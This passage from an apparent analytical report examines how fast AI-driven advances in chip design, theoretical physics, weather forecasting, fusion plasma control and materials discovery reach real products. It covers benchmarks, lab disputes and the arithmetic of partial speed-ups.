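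OpenAI's models used Synopsys's software to check that each change preserved the block's behaviour. This is harder than checking the arithmetic, because a result must also arrive at the right time. 郑 describes how a model that removes a register to save space can introduce an error that ordinary tests miss, because data flows through without interruption in those tests. In use, the next block sometimes signals that it is busy, and the removed register may have been where a result waited. If new data arrives at that moment, it can overwrite the result.

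Programs that prove two circuits equivalent can catch such faults, but for complicated blocks the proof may not finish, which leaves the engineers unsure whether the circuit is correct.

A circuit that passes these checks may still lose its advantage during layout. For example, sharing one adder between two tasks removes gates, but data may then have to travel further along long wires, which are slow and need extra gates to boost the signal. AMD decided to manufacture some of the changes, which suggests that those changes kept their advantage.

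### AI agents in design software

OpenAI also tested how well its models could design complete small processors. It used two open designs, PicoRV32 and Ibex, and scored 9,881 attempts. In one task the models improved the existing RTL, and in the other they wrote new RTL from a written specification. A design scored zero if it gave wrong results or took up more than 16 times the original area. Otherwise the score depended on

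instructions per clock cycle × clock cycles per second,

which is the number of instructions the processor completes each second. The number of instructions per cycle came from test programs that the models hadn't seen, and the clock speed was an estimate from free synthesis software.

GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score on both processors when the models had similar budgets. The models generally did better when they started from a specification than when they modified the existing design. That may be because they could choose a new structure, but they could also leave out features of the original, such as counters that track performance. The area limit was also generous, and the scores didn't include wiring delays. A company would have to address all of these issues before tape-out.

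Design software companies are now building AI agents that can run their programs, read the error reports and try again. Synopsys plans to make Autopilot, a product with seven specialised agents, generally available by the end of 2026, according to *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026). It is also working with OpenAI to train a model, GPT-Synopsys, to use design software as an experienced engineer would. These agents could save a lot of time, because engineers spend much of a project reading reports and making corrections. But each full layout takes hours or days of computing, so an agent that tries many bad ideas would be slow and expensive.

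Nvidia has trained language models on its internal documents about past processors, and junior engineers can ask them how a circuit block works instead of interrupting a senior colleague. Tom's Hardware reports that the company is still a long way from having AI design chips without human input.

### Redwood and Frostbite

Redwood, an AI processor for robots and drones, is closer to that goal. Two people wrote its specification, and an AI system from the start-up Architect Labs then designed and verified the chip in under two weeks. The system wrote all the RTL code, the tests and the chip's basic software. When the specification changes, the system can usually produce and check a new version within 48 hours.

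Redwood runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can rearrange by loading a file. This is a much stronger test than simulation, because the design has to run real software for long periods. A small version of Redwood runs language models such as Qwen at 250 MHz. The company found no bugs in the first version it moved from simulation to the FPGA.

Architect Labs also projects that Redwood, if Samsung made it with its 8-nanometre process, would do 1.75 times as much work as Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano and use 1.9 times less power. That would make it about 3.3 times as efficient (the company gives 3.4, presumably from unrounded figures). The Jetson's performance was measured, while Redwood's is projected from the FPGA. Testing on an FPGA can show that the logic is right, but not how fast the final layout will run, how hot it will get or how many of the chips will work.

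Verification may not be finished either. The tests covered more than 95% of the code and of the planned situations in every block. That is a normal standard for commercial chips, most of which still need a second version.

Frostbite is a more radical design than Redwood and is at an earlier stage. AI agents designed it as a new CPU architecture, whereas Redwood is a new example of a familiar kind of processor. In tests before manufacture, Frostbite did 4.59 times as much work per watt as an in-order core, a simple processor that handles instructions strictly in sequence. The advantage fell to 3.83 times on the 15 test programs that AI hadn't tuned, according to Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*. The lower figure is probably a better guide to Frostbite's efficiency on ordinary software. It is still a large gain if it holds after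 layout, where long wires and the clock often use more power than early estimates suggest.

Neither design is close to being a product. If Architect Labs had a finished layout of Redwood today, an advanced factory would need 14 to 20 weeks to make the chip, packaging and testing could take another six, and the 1,000-hour stress test would take six more. The total would be 26 to 32 weeks, assuming no faults, no queue at the factory and no delay in finding customers. Designing the chip in two weeks instead of two years would save a lot of time and money, but the designers could not control most of the remaining wait.

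Start-ups have extra difficulties. AMD can put a better block into a processor that customers already plan to buy, and it has factory capacity and software ready. A start-up has to arrange all of that, and a robot maker that already uses Nvidia's software would have to adapt its programs to the start-up's chip. Paying for manufacture is also risky because most first attempts contain faults. Architect Labs offers one way around this by letting other companies include Redwood in their own larger chips.

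### Lags for a block, a project and an architecture

| Change | First result | Furthest stage reached | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block: Nvidia's arithmetic circuits | 2021 | On sale in 2022 | About 1 year |
| Block: AlphaChip layouts | April 2020 | In cloud service in August 2023 | 3.3 years |
| Block: Jalapeño's arithmetic units | Early 2025 | Working samples by June 2026 | About 1.5 years |
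| Block: AMD's graphics processor | By November 2026 | In a taped-out design | Under 5 months of design work |
| Whole project: Jalapeño | Early 2025 | Working samples by June 2026 | 9 months to tape-out, about 1.5 years to samples |
| New design: Redwood | By August 2026 | Running on an FPGA | Under 2 weeks of design work |
| New architecture: Frostbite | By November 2026 | Pre-silicon tests | No silicon yet |

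An improved block seems to take between one and three and a half years to reach customers, depending largely on when the next chip is due. If a company tapes out a chip every 12 months and an improvement is ready at a random moment, the improvement waits an average of six months for the next tape-out. OpenAI planned 14 months between Jalapeño's tape-out and its use. Adding that gives an average total of 20 months, with a range of 14 to 26. With a tape-out every two years, the average is 26 months and the maximum is 38. Actual times are a little longer because engineers stop accepting changes some time before tape-out.

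OpenAI's Jalapeño is the only good case of a whole project. Its design took 9 months instead of the usual 18 to 24, but OpenAI's schedule still allows nearly two years from initial design to service. OpenAI says a second generation is well advanced. That chip's schedule will be better evidence of what AI contributes, because the team and its partners will already be in place.

No one has yet measured the lag for an AI-designed architecture, so older ones have to serve as a guide. Acorn, a British computer company, began designing the first ARM processor in 1983 and had a working chip in April 1985. It sold a development system in 1986 and a home computer based on the processor in 1987. Researchers at Berkeley started RISC-V, the open instruction set that PicoRV32 and Ibex use, in 2010, and commercial chips for it went on sale in 2016. Both architectures needed compilers, operating systems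 and programmers willing to support them, and Frostbite will too.

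## How quickly are AI advances in physics and materials being put to use?

AI weather forecasts entered routine service in 2025, about three years after the first competitive research models. AI's results in theoretical physics haven't led to any product, and hardly any materials that AI helped find are on sale. How soon an advance is used depends heavily on what kind it is, because a better circuit can go into the next chip, while there may be no existing product that can use a result in physics or materials.

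| Kind of advance | Leading example | First result | Furthest stage so far | What it still needs, or needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical calculation | Proof that Yang–Mills theory exists | 2026 | A checked proof | Somebody to find a use for it |
| Simulation | Global weather forecasts | 2022 | Routine service in 2025 | Past data and an existing user |
| Control of machines | Shaping the plasma in fusion devices | Mid-1990s | Experiments on research devices | A power station to control |
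| New materials and devices | GNoME's predicted crystals | 2023 | Laboratory samples | A recipe, a factory process, qualification and a buyer |

### Fifty calculations and 56 research projects

AI is strongest at calculation. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) describe the test in which GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. They asked experts for problems from current research whose answers were easy to check, hard to guess and impossible to look up. Many contributors modified a calculation from one of their own recent papers. For example, one problem is a four-dimensional version of a black-hole calculation originally done in five dimensions. Suvrat Raju, who co-wrote the original paper, needed about a day to adapt the calculation.

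Each agent could search the web and write programs but got no human hints. The answers were numbers, so a program could mark them. Astra's whole run cost $116.28, or about $2.37 per correct answer.

Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 problems, and the best openly available model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, solved 27. Without the web, Astra still solved 46, which suggests it has memorised much of the research literature. Chandra and colleagues ran each test only once. If the problems were a random sample of such calculations, Astra's true success rate could be as low as 89%, at 95% confidence. Even that would be remarkable, because most physicists couldn't attempt such problems outside their own speciality.

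But a well-defined calculation comes late in a physicist's work. Someone must first propose a theory, choose a question worth asking and turn it into something that can be calculated. If the calculation proves too hard, a good researcher finds an easier one that is still interesting. In Chandra and colleagues' experience, current agents are poor at changing direction like this, and they often propose problems about details that physicists find dull.

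Scores are much lower when the task is a whole project. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) turned 56 projects that physicists had completed themselves into tasks for AI agents. The original projects took an average of about 270 days. An agent gets a short brief, like one a supervisor might give a new student, and has up to ten hours to review the literature, choose a method, do the work and write a paper. To pass, it must get the numbers right and meet every requirement the task's author considers essential.

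Claude Opus 5.5 passed 46 of its 168 attempts, or 27.4%, and Astra passed 23.2%. Opus got the numbers right in 45.8% of its attempts, which means many of its failures came from other parts of the research. Physicists also read Astra's failed attempts from an earlier round and found that the reasoning wasn't rigorous enough in 48% of them, and that the agent lacked an expert's sense of what mattered in 34%. Lack of physics knowledge was rarely the problem. Some agents checked a result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption as the result, so the check couldn't reveal the mistake.

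Nine of Astra's 168 attempts in that earlier round failed only because of errors in the tasks or the grading. You and colleagues fixed those errors and re-ran or regraded the affected attempts before calculating the pass rates above. Scores are rising quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in this test from OpenAI's previous generation, passed 7.1%. On an older set of research problems called CritPt, The Decoder reported that Gemini 3 Pro Preview, among the best models in late 2025, scored only 9.1%.

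### Will physics follow mathematics?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told Kagan-Kans that some physicists think their field is only 6 to 12 months behind mathematics. Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, expects AI to do most of the creative steps and write complete papers by the summer of 2027. He thinks that a year later, physicists may no longer understand what it is doing. During his interview, Schwartz counted 20 AI sessions running on his computer, each with 10 to 20 agents.

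The main argument against this view is that physics depends on experiments. Several theories can be free of contradictions and fit all existing measurements, and only a new measurement can decide between them. Marcela Carena, director of Canada's Perimeter Institute, makes this point in *Определена отрасль знаний, где ИИ бессилен* (Чанг, 2026), a Russian translation of a New York Times article. Frank adds that scientists often have to observe something before they know there is anything to explain, since nobody derived the existence of mountains or living things from axioms.

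Quantum gravity is the extreme case. To observe gravity's quantum effects directly, physicists would need a particle collider about 10¹⁵ times as powerful as the Large Hadron Collider, whose ring has a radius of about 4.3 km. With the same magnets, the radius grows in proportion to the energy, so the new ring would need a radius of

4.3 km × 10¹⁵ = 4.3 × 10¹⁵ km,

or about 450 light years. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Kagan-Kans that the field has plenty of ideas and lacks experiments.

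The two sides are partly talking about different things: Schwartz is forecasting how soon AI will write good papers, while Carena is describing how physicists find out whether a paper is true. Schwartz may well be right about the papers. High-energy theorists posted about 30% more of them in the first ten months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, though experiments haven't sped up to match. The largest annual rise in papers in the previous 20 years was 8%.

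The argument from experiment is also weaker in the parts of physics that matter most for products. A laboratory can measure the magnetism of a thin film in days, and measurements of that kind led to the discovery of giant magnetoresistance. The physics of materials, light and fluids is therefore a better guide than quantum gravity to when AI's work in physics will lead to devices. Michael Brenner, who holds a Harvard chair and leads work on AI for science at Google, tells Chang that there has never been a better time to be a physicist. He has a stake in the technology, but easier calculation does give experimenters more ideas to test.

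### Does any of the new physics imply a device?

None of the best-known results has been put to use in a product. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) reports that in February a model proposed a formula for a gluon interaction that many physicists had thought could not happen. Gluons are the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. A second model proved the formula. In September Anthropic reported that Claude had completed a nine-loop calculation in particle physics. Each extra loop makes the answer more precise and the work much harder. Both results help theorists make predictions about particles, but no product currently needs those predictions.

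OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem gives aircraft designers no reason to change their programs, even though engineers use the equations to design aircraft. It shows that a smooth flow obeying the equations can develop an infinite value in a finite time. A real fluid can't do this, because it consists of molecules and the equations stop applying at that scale. Engineers' programs also don't simulate the smallest swirls.

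**Yang–Mills theory** dates from 1954 and underlies the modern account of the strong nuclear force. Physicists had used it successfully for decades without knowing whether it made complete mathematical sense. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved in 1,147 pages that the theory exists in four dimensions, which is half of another million-dollar problem. Physicists reacted calmly because the proof confirmed what they had already assumed.

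Five physicists and mathematicians reviewed OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang-Mills theory exists. They report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to support OpenAI's announcement, so they wrote stronger tests, which OpenAI's material passed. They also found that the material did not properly credit the earlier work it builds on. According to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), OpenAI's announcement also extended to the full theory of the strong force and a unified theory that would describe particles at extremely small scales. On November 25 the reviewers released the rest of OpenAI's material and marked it as unassessed.

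**Quantum gravity.** On the same day, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran of Stanford posted an 83-page paper proposing a quantum theory of gravity in empty space. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that he had worked on parts of it with GPT-6 Astra for months, using about 400 million tokens and computing power provided by OpenAI. Chandrasekaran also works at OpenAI, according to Faisal's *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory* (2026).

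*Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (Oppenheim, 2026) argues that the paper it examines doesn't come close to establishing a theory of quantum gravity. Oppenheim, who works on a rival theory, used a group of Claude agents to list the known obstacles to this approach and check how the paper handles each. Of the 21 they found, the paper solves one, avoids seven, assumes away six and doesn't mention the other seven. Oppenheim hasn't checked every detail of the agents' work, but one objection is easy to follow. The theory must have the same symmetry as Einstein's, and the paper takes this as an axiom without showing that any theory satisfies all its axioms. Even a correct theory of quantum gravity would have no obvious use in a device, because its effects are far beyond the reach of any machine.

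Some of the less famous calculations are closer to practical use. TheoPhysEval includes problems on how electrons behave in materials, how air flows over a flat plate and how often axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, would turn into light inside a solid. The axion calculation could help someone design a detector. An engineer with a similar question can now get an answer for a few dollars instead of waiting for a specialist, which may eventually matter more for products than the announced breakthroughs. The effect would be hard to measure, because nobody announces the time saved on a single calculation.

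### Why weather forecasting was quick

In February 2022 Ryan Keisler, working alone, and a team led by Nvidia each published AI models whose global weather forecasts approached the quality of conventional ones. In November Huawei's Pangu-Weather beat the main forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which many forecasters consider the world's best. Google DeepMind's GraphCast followed in December. In 2023 ECMWF was showing experimental forecasts from outside models on its website. It also built its own model, AIFS, and put it into routine service on February 25, 2025.

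The market lag was three years from the first competitive models, or two years and three months from Pangu-Weather. It was about seven years from the first, cruder AI forecasts, which researchers published around 2018. Even the shortest lag isn't extraordinary for weather forecasting, since Sweden's air force took four years to adopt computer forecasts in the 1950s, when computers were far worse.

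Conventional weather models solve the equations of physics, while AIFS and GraphCast learn from past weather how the atmosphere changes. They take the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predict the state six hours ahead, and then use that prediction to make the next one. A ten-day forecast needs 40 such steps, which GraphCast completes in under a minute on a single chip.

The developers had excellent data to learn from. ECMWF had already combined decades of observations from satellites, balloons and weather stations into a consistent record of the whole atmosphere, which anyone could download. With four snapshots a day, 40 years of the record contain

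40 × 365.25 × 4 ≈ 58,000 examples,

each with millions of numbers. No comparable record exists for most questions about materials.

Forecasts were just as easy to score. Meteorologists had agreed for decades on how to measure a forecast's error, and they could test a new model on past years that its developers had left out of the training data, so they didn't have to wait ten years to learn whether it worked in different seasons. Before relying on its AI forecasts, ECMWF then compared them with the conventional ones every day.

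ECMWF also had users ready, because national weather services already received its forecasts and could take another set in the same format. They risked little because the conventional forecasts kept arriving, and no regulator had to approve the change. ECMWF says that the new model, AIFS, is up to 20% better than its conventional model on some measures and uses about a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast.

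Scoring can also push a model in the wrong direction. Many early AI models learned by minimising squared error, which rewards blurred forecasts. Suppose a storm will bring 10 mm of rain to one of two towns, with equal chances, and none to the other. A forecast of 10 mm for the first town and none for the second has a total squared error of 0 if it is right and 10² + 10² = 200 if it is wrong, for an average of 100. A forecast of 5 mm for both towns always has an error of 5² + 5² = 50, which is half as large, even though it cannot come true.

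ECMWF responded with a second model that produces many different forecasts and is trained using a score that rewards a realistic spread among them. It entered service in July 2025. The US weather service introduced its own AI models that December.

AI weather models still depend on the older system. They start from an estimate of today's weather that ECMWF makes with its conventional model, and they learned from a record of past weather made with the same kind of physics. They also have trouble with rare events. In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed the strongest hurricanes from a model's training data and found that it then underestimated such storms, which is a concern if the climate produces unprecedented weather.

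Other kinds of simulation have taken longer to reach customers. In 2007 Jörg Behler and Michele Parrinello showed that a neural network could learn the forces between atoms from quantum-mechanical calculations and then reproduce them far faster. Chemists and materials scientists now use such models widely. Matlantis, one of the commercial services based on this idea, opened in 2021, 14 years after the paper. Researchers needed much of that time to build models that worked for many elements, because each early network covered only the material it had learned from and they had no free record of 58,000 examples to start with.

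### Controlling a fusion plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnets to hold a very hot gas, called plasma, in place so that atomic nuclei can fuse. The plasma drifts and changes shape within thousandths of a second, so a computer must keep adjusting the magnets. In the mid-1990s, Christopher Bishop and colleagues used a small neural network to control the plasma's shape in COMPASS, a British tokamak. More than 30 years later, AI plasma control still isn't used commercially because no commercial fusion power station exists.

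Interest revived in February 2022, when Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne published experiments on a tokamak called TCV. Engineers usually design a separate controller for each feature of the plasma, such as its position or current. DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train one network to set the voltages of all 19 magnetic coils. It trained the network in a simulator because failed attempts on the real machine would have been slow and could have damaged it. The network then controlled the real machine directly, sending commands 10,000 times a second, and produced several plasma shapes, including two separate plasmas in the chamber at once.

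Two years later, a Princeton-led group used AI on the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego to avoid tearing instabilities, which can suddenly end a fusion experiment. One network estimated the risk of an instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead. A second, which adjusted the heating and the plasma's shape, was rewarded in training for high pressure only while the estimated risk stayed below a limit. This is closer to what a power station would need, because high pressure produces more fusion but also makes instabilities more likely.

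AI plasma control went from one successful experiment to another in two years, both on research machines. In October 2025 DeepMind announced a partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company building a tokamak called SPARC that it expected to switch on in 2027. SPARC is a demonstration machine and won't sell electricity, so the market lag for AI plasma control will probably run into the 2030s even if the software works perfectly.

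In 2016 DeepMind reported that recommendations from its AI had cut the energy Google used to cool its data centres by up to 40%. By 2018 Google was letting an AI system control the cooling of several data centres directly, within set limits and with operators ready to take over. It helped that the cooling equipment was already running around the clock, its sensors had collected years of data, and Google owned both the software and the buildings. By comparison, plasma control was a harder technical problem, but its main disadvantage is that there are no commercial fusion plants to use it yet.

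### GNoME's crystals and the dispute over A-Lab

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that GNoME had predicted 380,000 stable crystals. A compound counts as stable if GNoME estimates that no mixture of known compounds with the same elements in the same proportions has a lower energy. Such a compound shouldn't break down into something else at absolute zero. The calculation doesn't cover how to make the compound or whether it would be useful.

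DeepMind reported that other scientists had independently made 736 of the predicted structures, about 0.2% of the list. These matches are good evidence that the predictions are often right, but the scientists hadn't used GNoME, so the 736 don't count as materials that AI led anyone to make. In 2024 the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list and found little evidence of compounds that were new, believable and useful all at once. Many of the entries contain radioactive elements too scarce for practical use.

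On the day the GNoME paper came out, Gerbrand Ceder's group at Berkeley published results from A-Lab, an automated laboratory. Software chose target compounds from computed databases and suggested recipes based on published ones. Robots weighed and mixed powders, heated them in furnaces and measured the products with X-rays. If a recipe failed, the software proposed another. The group reported that A-Lab made 41 of 58 targets in 17 days, and described the 41 compounds as novel.

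Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and their colleagues went through the X-ray data and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. About two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered versions of known compounds. The databases assume that every atom has its own place in the crystal. In a real sample, two similar metals may be scattered at random over the same places, and heat favours this. If two metals share the places equally, random mixing at 1,000°C (1,273 K) lowers the free energy by

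kT ln 2 ≈ 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ × 1,273 × 0.69 ≈ 0.076 electronvolts

for each place, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. The orderly version forms only if its energy is lower by more than roughly this amount. X-ray patterns of the two versions look very similar, and A-Lab's automatic analysis couldn't reliably tell them apart.

Ceder replied that the purpose was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that a human could analyse the samples more carefully. The robots worked day and night and made powders that often resembled their targets. But the critics seem to be right about novelty, the part of the result that made the headlines. Microsoft had a similar problem in 2025 with MatterGen, a model that generates crystals to order. Its one laboratory-made example closely matched a compound that chemists had reported in 1972.

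### Automated laboratories in 2026

Automated laboratories have since attracted a lot of money. Periodic Labs, whose founders include one of GNoME's leading developers, announced $300 million in funding in September 2025 to build AI-run laboratories. In December 2025, Google DeepMind said it would open an automated materials laboratory in Britain in 2026. Ceder's group has moved on to more difficult materials. In a 2026 paper, Fei, Rendy and colleagues describe a laboratory where language models help plan experiments on lithium compounds that spoil in air and might be useful in batteries.

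Experiments are also getting faster. In 2025 Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University replaced separate experiments with a continuous flow of changing ingredients, which a sensor measures as they react. The group collected at least ten times as much data as with its earlier method. The new method works for liquids and tiny suspended particles, but a ceramic powder still has to spend hours in a furnace.

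At A-Lab's original rate of 58 targets in 17 days, a single laboratory would need

380,000 × 17/58 ≈ 111,000 days,

or about 300 years, to try each of GNoME's stable crystals once. A hundred such laboratories could do it in three years, and a sensible shortlist would take far less. Making a first sample therefore looks like a problem that money can solve. The laboratories still produce only small amounts, often without measuring the property that a customer cares about, and a manufacturer would have to find out separately whether the material can be made by the tonne.

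### What has been made, scaled up and sold?

| Project | Starting candidates | Made in a laboratory | Scaled up | On sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNoME (2023) | 380,000 | 736, by people not using GNoME | None known | None known |
| A-Lab (2023) | 58 | 41 reported, probably none new | None known | None known |
| Microsoft and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2024) | 32 million | A battery electrolyte | None known | None known |
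| MatterGen (2025) | Thousands | 1, probably not new | None known | None known |
| HRL Laboratories' aluminium powder (2017) | Thousands | 1 | Yes | Since 2019 |

The electrolyte is the best recent example of an AI prediction being tested quickly. In less than nine months, Microsoft's models narrowed 32 million candidates to 18, and the national laboratory made one of them and tested it in a battery. The material could replace up to 70% of the electrolyte's lithium with sodium. A working sample must still be developed into a product, a long process that lasted from 1979 to 1991 for lithium-ion batteries.

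HRL's powder did reach customers. Strong aluminium alloys used to crack when engineers 3D-printed them. HRL found that coating the powder with certain nanoparticles prevented this. Citrine Informatics' machine learning software for materials helped narrow down thousands of combinations. HRL published the result in 2017 and was selling the powder two years later. Customers could use it in printers they already owned, which again fits the pattern of fast replacements. AI's role was modest, since people had the central idea and the software helped them choose an ingredient.

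This small count probably misses some products, because companies that make paint, adhesives or batteries have used machine learning to adjust recipes for years and rarely announce which products came from it. GNoME is only three years old, and under the 20-year rule hardly any of its crystals would be in large-scale production yet, so the table can't show that AI has failed in materials. It does show a steep drop from the number of materials predicted to the number made as samples.

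AI-designed devices have been in use since at least 2006, when NASA launched three small satellites with antennas that a computer had evolved by repeatedly varying and testing designs in simulation. Engineers could easily make the bent-wire antennas and test them in a laboratory before launch, and NASA had a mission that needed them. In 2025, Mario Krenn and colleagues published 50 computer-generated designs for gravitational-wave detectors, some of which should outperform the best human designs. Nobody has built any of them. A full-size detector costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more and takes many years to build.

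**Protein structure prediction** reached researchers quickly but is taking much longer to produce drugs. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won a blind test of protein structure prediction in November 2020, after learning from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. DeepMind released the program and a free database eight months later, and biologists began using them at once. No regulator appears to have approved a drug whose design began with an AlphaFold prediction. Isomorphic Labs, the company DeepMind's founder set up to design such drugs, had hoped to begin human trials in 2025, but in January 2026 it moved the target to the end of 2026. An industry study of trials between 2011 and 2020 found that about 8% of drugs that enter human trials win approval, after an average of 10.5 years. At those rates, a drug that began trials at the end of 2026 would have about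 a one in twelve chance of approval, probably around 2037.

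## Which delays can AI shorten, and will the old lags hold?

If AI designs a drug in a week instead of three years, the human trials will still take about a decade. AI saves time only on the steps it changes, so its effect on a whole project depends on how long the other steps take.

### The arithmetic of partial speed-ups

Suppose the steps of a project follow one another, and step i normally takes a time tᵢ. If AI makes that step sᵢ times faster, the whole project takes

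T = t₁/s₁ + t₂/s₂ + … + tₙ/sₙ.

For a step that AI doesn't affect, s is 1. Consider a chip project with 18 months of design, 4 of fabrication and 6 of testing, which is roughly typical of real chips. If design becomes ten times faster, the total falls from 28 months to

18/10 + 4 + 6 = 11.8 months.

Now consider a material that needs 2 years of discovery and 18 years of scale-up and qualification. If discovery becomes ten times faster, the total falls from 20 years only to

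2/10 + 18 = 18.2 years.

The same improvement saves 58% of the time for the chip and 9% for the material.

| What AI does | Chip project (normally 28 months) | Material (normally 20 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Makes design or discovery ten times faster | 11.8 months | 18.2 years |
| Makes design or discovery instantaneous | 10 months | 18 years |
| Makes only the later steps twice as fast | 23 months | 11 years |
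| Makes every step twice as fast | 14 months | 10 years |

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after the engineer Gene Amdahl, who made a similar argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. For the material, a modest improvement in scale-up and qualification would save far more time than a perfect discovery machine.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) applies related reasoning to research. The company classified 207,049 research sessions from August and September 2026, surveyed 528 researchers and modelled how much more research the same budget could produce. With today's AI in wide use, output would rise by a factor of 1.96 in computing and 1.41 in chemistry, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026). The formula roughly reproduces the difference. Researchers in laboratory sciences spend about 40% of their time on physical work. If AI leaves that alone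 and makes everything else 1.94 times faster, each result takes

0.4 + 0.6/1.94 ≈ 0.71

of the time it used to, which means about 1.41 times as many results.

When Anthropic modelled AI doing all the non-physical work, output rose 15 to 16 times in some computational fields but only three to four times in biology, chemistry and materials science. The simple formula would cap the laboratory sciences at 1/0.4 = 2.5 times, so Anthropic's model presumably allows scientists to replace some laboratory work with non-physical work done by AI. Anthropic calls these figures scenarios, not forecasts, as 박 (2026) notes in *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*. The figures largely exclude the cost of equipment and materials, and the quality of the hypotheses.

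The study's record of actual use is more reliable. Gathering data takes 28.6% of research time but accounts for about 12% of Claude sessions. Researchers hardly used Claude for the 20% of tasks that a language model had rated least suited to AI, most of which were physical.

Higher output per year also does not necessarily shorten the time to a product. A laboratory that doubles its staff may finish twice as many projects a year while each project takes as long as before.

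### What if the steps change?

The formula assumes that a project has the same steps with or without AI and that each step waits for the one before. Neither has to be true. Suppose the material's 18 later years consist of six two-year rounds of making and testing samples, three years of building a factory and three years of qualification. If AI chooses recipes so well that three rounds are enough, the total becomes

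0.2 + (3 × 2) + 3 + 3 = 12.2 years.

If the company also builds the factory during the last rounds of testing, the total falls to 9.2 years. The project takes less than half as long, even though no furnace or test is any faster.

Battery researchers have done something like this on a small scale. In 2020 a group from Stanford, MIT and the Toyota Research Institute looked for the ten-minute charging method that wears out a battery most slowly. Running one battery until it fails can take more than a month. The group trained one program to predict a battery's life from its first 100 charges and used another to choose which methods to try next. The group searched 224 methods in 16 days and estimated that testing them all to failure would have taken more than 500 days. But these batteries were already on sale, so nobody had to learn how to manufacture them.

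AI can help even when experiments remain the slowest step. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) points out that AI can compare earlier results with many competing hypotheses, which helps researchers design the next experiment. AI might also save a company years by searching only for materials that its existing machines can process, so that it doesn't need to build a new factory.

Overlapping steps is riskier. If a factory costs $500 million and there is a 30% chance that a late change to the recipe makes it useless, the expected loss is $150 million. Building early is worthwhile only if the company gains more than that by selling the material three years sooner.

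### More ideas than laboratories can test

AI can also make the wait longer. Suppose a laboratory can test ten ideas a month and AI increases the supply from ten a month to twelve. The queue grows by two a month, so after two years 48 ideas are waiting, and a new idea at the back will wait nearly five months to be tested.

The September 2026 survey by Codreanu and colleagues suggests this is happening. Of the 637 American and British scientists surveyed, 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years.

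Experiments aren't most scientists' main constraint, though. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), physical experiments or data collection held back nearly a quarter of the scientists, and closer to a third of those in the physical sciences and engineering. In an OpenAI survey of 251 academics, who could each choose up to three constraints, 51.8% chose limited time or staff, 43.8% funding and 25.5% difficulty in validating or reproducing results (reported in EconoTimes, *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery*, 2026).

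Checking AI's work uses up part of the time it saves. In Codreanu and colleagues' survey, Hall reports, 89% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking its work, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Someone who saves seven hours a week and spends a quarter of that on checking gains 5.25 hours. In the physical sciences, checking a prediction often requires doing the experiment.

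The survey may overrepresent heavy users of AI because it recruited scientists from online panels, and it relied on their own accounts of their backlogs. Nobody assessed the ideas in those backlogs, though Codreanu told Gamble that many are probably worth considering.

A longer queue need not delay the best ideas if laboratories test them first. Codreanu expects AI to help by ranking ideas on feasibility, novelty and expected value, but somebody has to decide how much each criterion matters. About half of the scientists said AI encourages safer projects in their own work. If laboratories use AI to pick the tests most likely to succeed, they may get more results but fewer important ones.

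Automated laboratories would increase the number of tests. But the Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall that so far they can handle only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that they can be prohibitively expensive.

### The delays that remain

The delays after discovery have four main causes, and AI affects each differently.

| Cause | Example | How AI could help | What it can't easily change |
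|---|---|---|---|
| Physical time | A 1,000-hour stress test for chips | Predict the outcome from early measurements | How fast materials age or crystals grow |
| Capital and factories | A new chip factory | Improve the plant's design and attract investors | Construction and deliveries of machines |
| Regulation and trust | Drug trials, aircraft certification | Choose candidates that are less likely to fail | The need for evidence from real use |
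| Demand | Utilities that are content with copper cables | Lower the price or find better uses | Customers who don't need the product |

Physical tests can sometimes be shortened. The chip test takes 1,000 hours at 125°C to simulate about nine years of use. By the same ageing formula, a test at 150°C would need about 300 hours. But a hotter chip may fail in ways it never would in normal use, for instance because its plastic packaging breaks down. AI may help engineers judge which shortcuts are safe, but they will need chips that have aged at normal speed to check the predictions.

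Factories take years to build even for experienced companies. The Taiwanese chip maker TSMC started work on its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024. AI could still have a large indirect effect, because the return investors need depends on the total wait. At the 20.5% annual return that Musso used, each dollar invested must grow to $42 if the wait is 20 years, but only to about $6.50 if it is ten. With a shorter wait, companies would drop fewer materials, which would raise p as well as bring products forward.

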